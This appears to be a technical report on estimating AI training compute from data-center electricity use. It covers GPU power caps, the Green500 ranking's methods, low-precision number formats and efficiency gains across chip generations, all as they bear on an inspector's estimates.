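Training a language model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which is easy to split into parallel work. AI accelerators therefore take Blue Gene's approach much further. An H100's clock peaks at 1.98 GHz, not far above Blue Gene/Q's 1.6 GHz, but it can perform up to 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, or roughly half a million per cycle. A Blue Gene/L chip did eight per cycle, although in the more demanding FP64 format.

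Operators can also change the balance between speed and power after they buy the chips by setting a power cap in watts. The chip lowers its clock and voltage to stay within the cap. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, measured how power caps affect the training of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It compared the H100 with the H200, which has similar computing circuits but faster memory, in servers with four accelerators each. The last column below divides speed by the power cap, assuming each chip draws the full cap.

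| Chip | Power cap | Tokens per second | Share of speed at 700 W | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 200 W | 9,699 | 32% | 48 |
| H100 | 400 W | 24,853 | 82% | 62 |
| H100 | 700 W | 30,271 | 100% | 43 |
| H200 | 200 W | 8,915 | 26% | 45 |
| H200 | 400 W | 22,286 | 65% | 56 |
| H200 | 700 W | 34,107 | 100% | 49 |

Capped at 400 W, 57% of its full power limit, the H100 kept 82% of its speed. This is almost exactly what the cube rule predicts, since 0.82³ is 0.55. The rule fails for the H200, which kept only 65% of its speed under the same cap. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) report a likely reason in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*. They found that the H200's memory can draw up to about 220 W, against 120 W for the H100's, and that the memory's clock does not slow down under a cap, so the computing circuits get only the remaining power.

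Ujeniya and colleagues also ran FP64 matrix multiplications on 16 chips of each type. Between 500 and 700 W, each additional 100 W made the chips only about 10% faster, so 40% more power made them about 21% faster.

Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia reported similar results in *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles*, which tested preset combinations of power limits, clock speeds and memory settings. On H100s, these presets cut power by 18–36% and speed by 3–16%. On the newer B200, they cut data center power by 9–12% and slowed AI workloads by 2–3%. A site with a fixed power supply could use the savings to install more chips and do 6–8% more work in total.

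Lower clocks can save more energy when chips spend time waiting. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, found that Nvidia's default settings run chips near their peak clock even while they wait for data or for other chips. When separate groups of H100s generated answers and trained the model, lower clocks cut the GPUs' energy use per token by 24–28% and slowed the work by at most 1.3%. When the same chips alternated between the two tasks, on H100s or the newer GB200s, the savings were 5–12%. These figures exclude CPUs, networks and cooling.

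Smaller chips also have some room to save energy. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) reports that choosing a separate clock speed for each type of calculation cut the training energy of an Nvidia A4000 by 9.6% with no loss of speed.

### Where a lower cap stops helping

In the Erlangen measurements, the H200 did less work per joule at 200 W than at 700 W. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that efficiency can drop abruptly when Nvidia Blackwell GPUs run a reasoning model one request at a time. Speed stayed at about 48 tokens per second under power caps between 400 and 600 W, because memory limited it. At 300 W, speed fell to about a third of that, and each token took 2.5 times as much energy. With four requests arriving per second, however, 300 W was the most efficient setting by a small margin.

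Newer chips may also leave less room for savings. When Narayanaswamy and colleagues lowered only the B200's clock, the chip ran 10% slower and data center power fell by 5%, so the site did less work per joule. They explain that the B200 already runs at an efficient combination of voltage and frequency, and that slowing it doesn't reduce the power drawn by the rest of the system. Their preset profiles did better because they also cut power to parts of the chip that the workload barely used.

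### What an inspector could get wrong

The power drawn by the rest of the server also affects an inspector's estimate. At the 100 MW site, each H100 and its share of the server drew about 1 kW, of which the chip could draw up to 700 W. Suppose the operator caps the chips at 400 W and the remaining 300 W stays the same. Each chip and its share of the server now need 0.7 kW, so the site can power about 110,000 H100s instead of 77,000. If each runs at 82% of its former speed, the site performs about 17% more operations, or 2.4 × 10^26 instead of 2.1 × 10^26 over 90 days. An inspector who did not know about the cap would underestimate the number of chips by 30% but the operations by only about 15%, because each chip runs slower.

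Operators have reason to run chips below their maximum power when electricity is scarcer than chips. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), engineers simulated large training runs at a site with a fixed power budget. They found that the site's total speed rose when they lowered each accelerator's power limit and installed more accelerators. Nvidia advertises that its efficiency settings allow up to 30% more GPUs in a 500 MW facility. Total computing speed would rise by a smaller percentage than the number of GPUs, since each GPU would run more slowly.

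A cap can also change from hour to hour. The scheduling method in *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) slows jobs with flexible deadlines to save power. It relies on each extra watt adding less speed than the one before. In the H100 example, lowering the cap from 700 W to 400 W would cut the site's power by 30% and its operations by 18%. An inspector who assumed that computing fell as much as power would overstate the drop in computing.

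Ujeniya and colleagues found that power draw differed by up to 100 W depending on whether they filled the matrices with random or constant values, because random data makes more transistors switch. They also found that some chips consistently drew more memory power than others of the same model.

These effects are small compared with differences between chip designs. In the Erlangen tests, AMD's MI300X trained Llama 3 8B at 16,843 tokens per second with a 750 W cap. Matching one H100 at 700 W would take 1.8 of these chips and almost twice the power. Software may explain some of that gap, since the researchers suspected it of slowing the AMD chip on another AI model, but the measured power would be higher either way.

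An inspector in 2005 who assumed conventional efficiency would have estimated Blue Gene/L's peak speed at 30 to 65 teraflops from its 1.8 MW power draw, when the machine could reach 360. Knowing that the racks held Blue Gene hardware, or seeing a data sheet for the chip, would have removed most of that error. An inspector of an AI site likewise gains more from learning which accelerators it uses than from measuring its power more precisely.

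## What the Green500 ranking measures

The Green500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by FLOPS per watt instead of speed. A Blue Gene/P took first place on the first list in November 2007, and new editions have appeared about twice a year since. Together they form a long public record of how much arithmetic large machines do per joule. The scores are hard to use directly for converting megawatts to AI training operations, because they differ widely between machines and describe FP64 arithmetic, which AI training rarely uses.

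### Estimated power on the first list

Computer scientist Wu-chun Feng started working on the problem in 2001 at Los Alamos National Laboratory. eWeek reported that he was struggling with a supercomputer that kept overheating because of its many power-hungry processors. In response, he built Green Destiny, a cluster of 240 low-power nodes. *Energy-Efficient Supercomputing Comes of Age with TOP500-Green500 Merge* (Feldman, 2016) puts its speed at 160 gigaflops and its power draw at three to five kilowatts. That is 0.03 to 0.05 gigaflops per watt, an efficiency that matched or beat most supercomputers of the day.

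*Making a Case for a Green500 List* (Sharma, Hsu and Feng, 2006) argued that ranking machines by speed alone had encouraged designs that used enormous amounts of power and needed extravagant cooling. Feng and Kirk Cameron, both then at Virginia Tech, launched the Green500 that year. They drew its candidates from the TOP500, which ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers, and used the same benchmark. Feng wanted a perfect measure of efficiency, but Jack Dongarra, a co-author of the TOP500, told him that none existed and that he should choose a measure and expect criticism.

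The first Green500 list drew criticism. According to Virginia Tech's *Inaugural Green500 List* (2007), more than 200 owners reported measured power, and the organisers estimated the peak power of the other machines from their specifications. Several owners, including the manufacturer SGI and US Department of Energy laboratories, had missed the deadline, so the ranking used estimates for their machines. They were able to supply measurements for a revised list in February 2008.

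An estimate based on peak power understates a machine's efficiency. The H100 servers that Newkirk and colleagues studied averaged at most 76% of their rated power, so a score based on the rating would be at least 24% too low. The organisers advised against comparing measured scores with estimated ones, although the list ranked them together.

Missing power measurements remained common well after the first list. In November 2008, 276 of the 500 sites submitted power figures, according to Redmondmag's *IBM-Based Systems Top List of Greenest Supercomputers* (2008). *Status of L1/L2/L3 Submissions* (Bates, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number was down to 182 in June 2021, with derived figures for the other 318 entries. Staff at a Fujitsu plant suggested making power reporting mandatory.

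### How a machine gets its score

The score is a single division:

gigaflops per watt = speed on High-Performance Linpack ÷ average power during the run

In High-Performance Linpack (HPL), the machine solves a very large set of n equations in n unknowns. This takes about (2/3)n³ FP64 operations, and dividing that count by the time taken gives the speed. The operator may choose n, and usually makes it large enough to nearly fill the machine's memory, because large problems keep the processors busiest.

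The power figure is harder to obtain. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2007), in *Power Measurement Tutorial for the Green500 List*, showed owners how to meter one unit of a machine and derive the power of the whole from it. Scogland, Steffen and colleagues, in *A Power-Measurement Methodology for Large-Scale, High-Performance Computing*, later set out three levels of measurement quality. TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* gives the requirements in version 2.0:

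| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing nodes metered | At least 40 kW, or the largest of 2 kW, a tenth of the system and 15 nodes | The largest of 10 kW, an eighth of the nodes and 15 nodes | All |
| Other equipment included | Network | Everything the run uses | Everything the run uses |
| Estimates allowed | For the network | For everything except the nodes | None |
| Largest meter error | 5% | 2% | 1% |
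| What the owner reports | Average power in the main phase of the run | The same, plus the average over the full run | Energy used, converted to average power |

At Levels 1 and 2, owners may meter part of the machine and scale up the reading. On a very large machine, that part can be tiny. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that leads the TOP500, draws 42 MW, so a 40 kW sample would be less than 0.1% of it. Chips of the same model differ in how much power they draw, so the result then depends on which nodes the owner picks. The EE HPC Working Group's *New Considerations for the Level 1 Measurement Methodology* (2014) raises the same issue about an older rule that required owners to meter one sixty-fourth of the machine. Most owners choose Level 1, the easiest level, which accounted for 139 of the 182 measured entries in June 2021.

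The rules count the power used by cooling inside the machine, such as fans and self-contained liquid cooling, but do not list the building's chillers. A Green500 score is therefore based on the power that reaches the computers. An inspector would have to divide a utility's meter reading by the site's PUE before applying a score to it.

A score also depends on how the owner sets up the machine. KAIROS, a small French system that leads the Green500, has a score of 73.28 gigaflops per watt, but its listed speed of 3,046 teraflops and listed power of 46 kW give only about 66. Capella, a German machine with H100s, has a score of 68, but its listed speed and power give 54. The listed speed and power probably come from a run tuned for speed, and the score from another tuned for efficiency. Owners may change settings such as clock frequency, and the rules do not require them to list the changes.

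### The leading score since 2007

The table gives the highest score on selected lists.

| List | Leading machine | Main processors | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Blue Gene/P, Daresbury Laboratory, UK | IBM PowerPC | 0.357 |
| November 2008 | Cluster with the chip family of the PlayStation 3 | IBM Cell | 0.536 |
| 2011 | Blue Gene/Q | IBM PowerPC | 2.0 |
| November 2012 | Beacon, US | Intel Xeon Phi | 2.50 |
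| June 2013 | Eurora, Italy | Nvidia K20 | 3.21 |
| November 2014 | L-CSC, Germany | AMD FirePro S9150 | 5.27 |
| November 2015 | Shoubu, Japan | PEZY-SC | 7.03 |
| November 2024 | JEDI, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 72.7 |
| November 2025 | KAIROS, France | Nvidia GH200 | 73.28 |
| November 2026 | KAIROS, France | Nvidia GH200 | 73.28 |

The leader changed quickly at first. Virginia Tech's *The Green500 List* (2008) reports that the top score rose by 131 megaflops per watt between the first and third lists, a gain of more than a third in under a year. RCPmag's *IBMBased Systems Top List of Greenest Supercomputers* (2008) gives the top score for November 2008. From 2012 onwards, every leader in the table used accelerators.

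Between November 2007 and November 2025 the leading score rose 205-fold, an average of 34% a year, which doubles the score every 28 months. The average was 45% a year up to Shoubu and about 31% a year from Shoubu to JEDI, which first took the lead in June 2024. Progress was uneven within those periods. The leading score rose by more than 50% in the year to June 2022, after Hewlett Packard Enterprise introduced machines built entirely from AMD chips.

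In 2016 Feldman expected nobody to build a machine capable of one exaflop (10^18 operations per second) on 20 MW before 2022, and he saw signs that efficiency gains were slowing. Machines have since passed that goal, including JUPITER Booster in Germany, which reaches one exaflop on 15.8 MW.

The leading score has barely moved since June 2024. JEDI still led in November 2024 (TOP500, 2024). KAIROS overtook it a year later by less than 1%. The top three machines on that list shared the same design (TOP500, *November 2025*, 2025). Günsch, in *Green500*, found no change in the top ten in November 2026. If the leading score had kept rising by 31% a year after June 2024, it would now be about 140 gigaflops per watt.

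A shortage of new machines is part of the reason. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 newcomers in November 2026, the fewest it has recorded. The highest-ranked newcomer, in South Korea, uses the same GH200 chip that JEDI used in 2024. Some TOP500 machines use newer Nvidia chips, but none of the ten most efficient do. Chipmakers have put much of their recent effort into the short number formats that AI uses, and HPL doesn't measure performance in those formats. An inspector who used the Green500 to update a conversion rate for AI sites would wrongly conclude that two years of new chips had made no difference.

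The leading score could fall. A machine has to be among the 500 fastest to appear on the Green500, and the speed needed to qualify rose 7.3% between June and November 2026, to 2.857 petaflops. If it rises as much again by June 2027, KAIROS, the current leader, will narrowly fail to qualify. Unless a more efficient machine joins the list, the lead would then pass to ROMEO-2025, another French system, with 70.91 gigaflops per watt.

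### One conversion rate for all machines

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists speed and power for nine of the ten fastest machines in June 2026. Dividing speed by power gives each machine's efficiency.

| Machine | Country | Power | HPL speed | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC7 | Italy | 8.7 MW | 0.572 exaflops | 65.4 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 15.8 MW | 1.000 exaflops | 63.3 |
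| Alps | Switzerland | 7.1 MW | 0.435 exaflops | 61.0 |
| El Capitan | US | 29.7 MW | 1.809 exaflops | 60.9 |
| HPC6 | Italy | 8.5 MW | 0.478 exaflops | 56.5 |
| Frontier | US | 24.6 MW | 1.353 exaflops | 55.0 |
| LineShine | China | 42.2 MW | 2.198 exaflops | 52.1 |
| Aurora | US | 38.7 MW | 1.012 exaflops | 26.2 |
| Fugaku | Japan | 29.9 MW | 0.442 exaflops | 14.8 |

KAIROS, which tops the Green500, does about five times as much work per joule as Fugaku, and HPC6 falls between them. El Capitan and Fugaku make the clearest comparison because they draw almost exactly the same power. Their power draw alone would not show that El Capitan is four times as fast.

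If an inspector used HPC6's 56.5 gigaflops per watt to estimate speed from power draw for every machine in the table, seven of the nine estimates would be within 14% of the real speed. The estimate for Aurora would be 2.2 times the real speed, and the estimate for Fugaku 3.8 times. A single rate works fairly well for recent machines of conventional design but badly for the others. Fugaku dates from 2020 and has no accelerators. Aurora has accelerators but reached only 51% of its peak speed on HPL, compared with 82% for JUPITER Booster.

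Machines without accelerators can also differ greatly in efficiency. Neither LineShine nor Fugaku has any, but LineShine does 3.5 times as much work per joule. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) lists LineShine's LX2 processor at 60.3 teraflops in FP64 and 690 watts, or 87 gigaflops per watt. The whole machine achieves 52 gigaflops per watt. Its roughly 45,000 processors would draw about 31 MW at 690 watts each, three quarters of the metered 42 MW, and they reached 80% of their peak speed on HPL. Multiplying 87 by these two shares gives about 52, which accounts for the difference.

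The nine machines are among the fastest in the world, so the complete list probably has a wider range. In June 2026, 224 of the 500 systems had no accelerators. Old machines can also stay on the list while new ones surpass them. In mid-2008, the two previous TOP500 leaders ranked 43rd and 499th on the Green500. Since the first list, the lowest score had risen by only 0.39 megaflops per watt, while the highest had risen by 131.

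### Why small systems score higher

None of the ten fastest supercomputers appears in the Green500's top ten. According to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), efficiency tends to fall slightly as a system grows, which favours the smaller of two machines that use the same technology. A larger machine needs more network equipment per processor, and its processors spend more time drawing power while they wait for results from distant nodes. KAIROS draws 46 kW, about as much as five H100 servers. A 100 MW AI site would draw more than 2,000 times as much.

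The top scores make size look like a bigger factor in the ranking than it is. JUPITER Booster, which has the same basic design as KAIROS and about 370 times as many cores, gets 63.3 gigaflops per watt, 14% less than KAIROS's score. But if KAIROS's listed speed and power come from its fastest run, it got about 66 gigaflops per watt in that run, only 4% more than JUPITER Booster. The same calculation for ROMEO-2025, which also shares the design, gives about 62, slightly below JUPITER Booster. So much of the small systems' advantage may come from tuning. Feldman described the typical winners of the Green500's early years as small, customised machines designed to get the most speed from a fixed amount of power.

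Size also doesn't explain the order of the top three, since the Levante GPU extension, a German machine of the same design, has fewer cores than ROMEO-2025 but a lower score. Changes to machines are slow to appear in the lists. Helios GPU, in Poland, roughly tripled its core count between June and November 2026, yet its score stayed at 66.95, which suggests that the list kept the old measurement.

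### From FP64 to the arithmetic of AI

AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a Green500 score does not directly measure how well a machine handles them. The TOP500 organisers publish a mixed-precision benchmark, HPL-MxP, that comes closer.

HPL-MxP solves the same kind of equations as HPL but does most of the arithmetic in low precision. It first factors the matrix in low precision, which takes about (2/3)n³ operations for n equations and gives a rough solution. Then it checks in FP64 how far the solution is off, calculates a correction, and repeats until the answer is as accurate as one computed entirely in FP64. Each round takes only about 4n² operations. For a million equations, the low-precision stage needs about 170,000 times as many operations as one round of correction, so the speed depends almost entirely on low-precision arithmetic.

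The last column below divides each machine's HPL-MxP speed by the power it drew on HPL. These figures are approximate because the two benchmarks draw only roughly the same power, and Aurora's mixed-precision run used about 88% of the machine's cores.

| Machine | Main processors | HPL-MxP speed | Gain over HPL | HPL-MxP gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 16.7 exaflops | 9.2 times | 563 |
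| JUPITER Booster | Nvidia GH200 | 7.92 exaflops | 7.9 times | 502 |
| Frontier | AMD MI250X | 11.4 exaflops | 8.4 times | 463 |
| Aurora | Intel GPU Max | 11.6 exaflops | 11.5 times | 300 |
| LineShine | LX2, no accelerators | 7.92 exaflops | 3.6 times | 188 |
| Fugaku | Fujitsu A64FX, no accelerators | 2.0 exaflops | 4.5 times | 67 |
| CHIE-4 | Nvidia B200 | 3.3 exaflops | 24.4 times | not available |

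The gains range from 3.6x to 24.4x, so no single multiplier converts an FP64 score to a mixed-precision one. IT-Online attributes LineShine's modest gain to its lack of accelerators. SoftBank's CHIE-4 has the largest gain, partly because its B200 GPUs are comparatively weak in FP64.

Using the wrong multiplier can reverse a comparison. LineShine does twice as much work per joule as Aurora on HPL, but Aurora does about 1.6 times as much as LineShine in mixed precision. El Capitan and Fugaku both draw about 30 MW, but El Capitan's advantage also changes with the benchmark. It is 4.1 times as fast on HPL and about 8 times as fast on HPL-MxP, but only 1.1 times as fast on High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, because that test spends most of its time fetching data from memory.

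The H100 allows a rough comparison between Green500 scores and AI training. The two best systems with H100s on the June list scored about 68 gigaflops per watt, or 68 billion FP64 operations per joule. In the example of the 100 MW site, the H100s performed about 350 billion FP16 operations per joule at 35% utilisation, about five times as many. At 20% utilisation the multiplier would be about 3, and at 60% about 9. The right multiplier therefore depends on the hardware and on how well the training software uses it, which neither benchmark measures.

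Using a multiplier from a different chip would be worse. CHIE-4's multiplier of 24.4 would convert an H100 system's score to about 1,660 billion operations per joule. An H100 running at its FP16 peak and drawing its full 700 watts performs only about 1,400 billion, even without counting the power drawn by the rest of the server.

### Commercial sites missing from the list

Most of the largest AI sites have never had a Green500 score. Owners enter the rankings voluntarily, and to enter they must run HPL across the machine, which can't do paying work during the run. But SoftBank, Samsung and the Italian energy company Eni have systems on the June 2026 list, and Facebook had submitted a power measurement at one of the two stricter levels by 2021.

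Microsoft's Eagle is the only machine from a large American cloud company in the top ten of the TOP500. It has 14,400 H100s and reached 0.561 exaflops on HPL, but Microsoft reported no power figure, so it has no Green500 score. xAI's Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 accelerators, would probably rank near the top of the TOP500 if xAI entered it.

*全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report on the November list, relays the TOP500 organisers' view that growth has moved to "AI factories", their term for large AI clusters. It also cites Epoch AI's estimates that the AI computing capacity in use is equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, and that five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

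The 500 machines on the November 2026 list had a combined HPL speed of 19.57 exaflops. About 500,000 H100s could match that at Eagle's speed per chip, and The Information attributed roughly that many GPUs to xAI alone. The whole list corresponds to about 3% of Epoch AI's estimate of the AI capacity in use, though this comparison is crude because H100-equivalents measure speed in the formats AI uses, not in FP64.

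## How number formats and new chips change the work done per joule

The leading Green500 score has barely moved since 2024, but AI training chips have kept doing more arithmetic per joule. Some of the gain comes from new chips and some from shorter number formats, which take less energy per operation even on existing chips.

### Sixty tests on one chip

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how number format affects energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, the data center GPU that preceded the H100. In each test they multiplied matrices, calculated the exact number of operations from the matrices' sizes, and divided the energy used by that number. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of input data and two placements of the data in the chip's memory.

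FP32 operations on data that made many transistors switch used the most energy, 19.5 picojoules each. INT8 multiplications of zeros used the least, 0.79 picojoules, or about 25 times less. When one factor varied and the other two stayed fixed, format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, input data by 1.9 and memory placement by 1.04. The product of the three is 26.5, close to the measured spread, so the factors act almost independently.

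| Format | Peak speed of the A100 (trillion operations per second) | Measured energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 19.5 | up to 19.5 pJ |
| TF32 (FP32 with fewer digits) | 156 | between FP32 and FP16 |
| FP16 | 312 | 1.10–2.19 pJ |
| BF16 (16 bits, but the range of FP32) | 312 | about the same as FP16 |
| INT8 | 624 | from 0.79 pJ |

Fewer bits explain only part of the factor of 13.5, since an FP32 number is just four times as long as an INT8 number. The circuits also differ, because the A100 runs FP32 on its general-purpose cores and the other formats on tensor cores, which Nvidia designed for multiplying matrices.

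Going from FP16 to INT8 halves the bits and doubles the advertised speed, but the measured gains were smaller. An FP16 operation took 1.10 picojoules at its most efficient, and INT8 cut that by 29%. In the tests, the chip's speed rose only 25%, from 247 trillion operations per second in FP16 to 308 trillion in INT8.

Memory placement mattered little because the chip reuses each number many times after fetching it. The researchers expect a much larger effect in programs that spend most of their time fetching data.

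Whole models use more energy per operation than these tests suggest. Kimpson and colleagues also ran part of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text, with most of its arithmetic converted to INT8 and the rest left in FP16. Each operation added 2.5 to 3.2 picojoules to the chip's idle energy use, depending on the share of FP16 work. INT8 multiplications of zeros, measured the same way, added 0.53 picojoules.

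The results come from one model of chip, measured with its built-in energy counter, which has no published accuracy. Three more A100s gave figures within 2–3% of the first. The researchers could not set the clock speed, so any savings from lower voltage, which Blue Gene's designers exploited, would be additional. For oversight, they conclude that a power reading alone bounds the number of operations only loosely, but that the bound is much tighter if the inspector can also rerun the declared work.

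### Why shorter numbers take less energy

A chip multiplies two numbers much as people do on paper, by pairing every digit of one with every digit of the other. This takes 576 pairs for FP32 numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits, and 121 for FP16 numbers, which have 11. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a circuit for multiplying 4-bit whole numbers that uses 16 logic gates for the 16 pairs and 12 adders to sum them, or about 370 transistors. A 16-bit version would need roughly 16 times as many.

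By this rule, halving the number of bits would cut the energy of a multiplication to a quarter. The whole chip would save less because it also has to move the numbers, and halving their length only halves the energy for that. Ho and colleagues estimate that an FP16 operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and that fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. At its peak FP16 speed and full 700 watts, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation, nearly five times the energy of the arithmetic alone.

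In tests on the A100, BF16 and FP16 took about the same energy, even though BF16 has only 8 significant binary digits and multiplying two BF16 numbers involves about half as many pairs of digits. Either most of the energy goes to something other than multiplying digits, or the chip uses the same circuits for both formats.

### From FP32 to FP8 and below

Neural networks tolerate rounding errors well, so developers have been able to train them with shorter numbers. Epoch AI, which tracks more than 180 AI accelerators, reports a steady move to lower-precision formats as chipmakers have built hardware for them. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that chips' FP16 speed grew 36% a year and that new formats and tensor cores added further gains. Training in 16 bits usually still involves some FP32, because the chip sums long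 series of products in FP32 to keep rounding errors from accumulating.

Developers are now moving to 8 bits. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for the US electricity industry's research institute, described the change as likely within five years. In theory it would double the work per joule. According to the report, the gain would probably be smaller, because shorter numbers can make training less effective and the chips may run further below their peak speed. By March 2026, gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog summary of figures from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, described FP8 as the dominant format in both training and use.

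Power also limits how much speed a shorter format adds. The H100 can in theory perform about 2,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, but SemiAnalysis notes that it reaches its power limit first. Energy per operation then determines how fast the chip runs.

Researchers have also proposed training in 4 bits, but the savings cannot continue indefinitely, because two more halvings would reach a single bit. Epoch AI attributed an 8-fold gain over ten years to shorter formats. If each halving of the bits doubled the work per joule, another 8-fold gain starting from FP8 would require 1-bit numbers.

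### How rules count low-precision operations

Suppose a developer trains the same model twice on the same H100s, first in FP16 and then in FP8. Both runs need 10^25 operations, because the model's size and the amount of training text determine the count. If the chips run twice as fast in FP8 at the same power, the second run uses half the energy.

| | FP16 run | FP8 run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, all counted alike | 10^25 | 10^25 |
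| Operations weighted by bit length | 1.6 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Energy at the computers, at 35% utilisation | 7.9 GWh | 4.0 GWh |

The European Commission's guidelines use the plain count of operations, as do the EU threshold and the revoked US order. They treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images. The US order also covered integer operations, such as INT8 operations, while the EU rules mention only floating-point ones. The difference matters little so far because, according to Kimpson and colleagues, INT8 is not a viable format for the main phase of training a frontier model.

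US export controls on AI chips weight speed by bit length. Their measure, Total Processing Performance, multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. Epoch AI uses the same measure to compare chips. For the A100, in trillions, it gives

FP16: 312 × 16 = 4,992

INT8: 624 × 8 = 4,992

TF32, which takes up 32 bits in memory, also gives 4,992. A manufacturer therefore cannot make a chip look twice as powerful by quoting its speed in a shorter format.

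A rule can also specify the number format used to measure chip speed. The draft treaty that Parshall examines, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, exempts small clusters from registration. One of the limits for this exemption is 16 H100-equivalents, with each H100 counted at its peak FP16 speed.

Bit-weighting makes sense for hardware, because it measures how much a chip could do in any format. For a trained model, the plain count of operations is probably the better guide. If models learn equally well in FP8 and FP16, the same number of operations produces an equally capable model in either format, but a bit-weighted threshold would treat the FP8 run as half the size. However, if training in shorter formats takes more operations to reach the same result, the plain count will overstate the model's capability.

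The plain count is also harder to estimate from electricity. An inspector who assumed FP16 would underestimate the number of operations in the FP8 run by half. A bit-weighted estimate would be right if energy per operation fell in exact proportion to bit length. On the A100, FP16 and INT8 came close to that, using as little as 0.07 and 0.10 picojoules per bit, but the most energy-intensive FP32 operations used 0.6.

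### From the H100 to Blackwell

New chips change the work done per joule even when the number format stays the same. Nvidia's servers can be compared by their rated power per H100-equivalent, which Parshall gives for the H100 and its successor, Blackwell.

| Server | Rated power | H100-equivalents | Rated power per H100-equivalent | Peak FP16 operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 (8 GPUs, air-cooled) | 10.2 kW | 8 | 1.28 kW | 0.78 trillion |
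| DGX B200 (8 GPUs, air-cooled) | 14.3 kW | about 18 | 0.79 kW | 1.2 trillion |
| GB200 NVL4 (4 GPUs, liquid-cooled) | just over 6 kW | about 9 | 0.66 kW | 1.5 trillion |

The GB200 NVL4 needs about half as much power as the H100 server for the same peak speed. Part of its advantage over the B200 server may come from its liquid cooling, which moves some of the load outside the server. The H100 and B200 servers are both air-cooled, so comparing them is fairer, and the B200 does about 1.6 times as much work per joule as the H100.

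EPRI reports almost the same gain for the chips alone. A B200 is 2.27 times as fast as an H100 but is rated at 1,000 watts instead of 700, which makes it about 60% more efficient. The chips came out about two years apart, so efficiency grew roughly 27% a year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and describes the largest sites as approaching a gigawatt. At a full gigawatt, Colossus 2 would draw 0.67 kW per H100-equivalent. A site with the same capacity built from H100s would need 2.25 gigawatts, at the 1.5 kW per H100 that EPRI gives for large clusters.

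If the 100 MW site replaced its H100s with GB200 NVL4 servers that drew the same share of their rated power, it could run the equivalent of about 149,000 H100s instead of 77,000, and perform 4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days instead of 2.1 × 10^26. Switching to FP8 as well would raise the total to 8 × 10^26 if the developer got the full doubling. The site would still draw 100 MW, so an inspector who assumed H100s and FP16 would estimate only about a quarter of the operations.

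Buyers switch chip generations quickly. According to Epoch AI, the H100 and H200 accounted for 71% of spending on AI chips in the third quarter of 2024. By the last quarter of 2025 their share was 1%, and the Blackwell GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79%. A power-to-compute conversion rate for newly built sites can therefore go out of date in little more than a year, although older sites may keep their chips much longer.

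According to SemiAnalysis figures cited by gu-log, FP8 speed per watt rose 47% from the H100's generation to Blackwell and may rise 83% from Blackwell to its successor, Rubin. Together, the two steps would increase speed per watt by a factor of 2.7, or 28% a year if Rubin follows the H100 by about four years.

### How fast the power for a fixed count falls

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) had found the same rate for leading chips compared in FP16. The most efficient chip in that comparison was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule, against 1.4 trillion for the H100.

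If efficiency grows by a fraction g each year, the power needed to do a fixed number of operations in a fixed time halves every

ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years

If FLOPS per watt rises 40% a year, the energy needed per operation halves in about 2.1 years (0.693 ÷ 0.336). The 100 MW site needed about 4.8 MW for every 10^25 operations it did in 90 days. With chips 2.1 years newer, it would need about 2.4 MW.

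The estimate that FLOPS per watt grows 40% a year comes from only nine widely used chips, and EPRI cites a range of 30–60% around it. A larger set of about 50 GPUs released between 2010 and 2023 improved by 26% a year. That estimate is steadier, but the set includes many chips that AI developers rarely use for their biggest models. EPRI's forecasts use 33% a year as a baseline and 52% for a scenario in which 8-bit training doubles efficiency once over five years.

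| Yearly improvement | Where it comes from | Halving time | Power for 10^25 operations in 90 days, with chips five years newer than the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | about 50 GPUs, 2010–2023 | 3.0 years | 1.5 MW |
| 33% | EPRI's baseline | 2.4 years | 1.2 MW |
| 40% | leading AI chips | 2.1 years | 0.9 MW |
| 52% | EPRI's baseline plus 8-bit training | 1.7 years | 0.6 MW |

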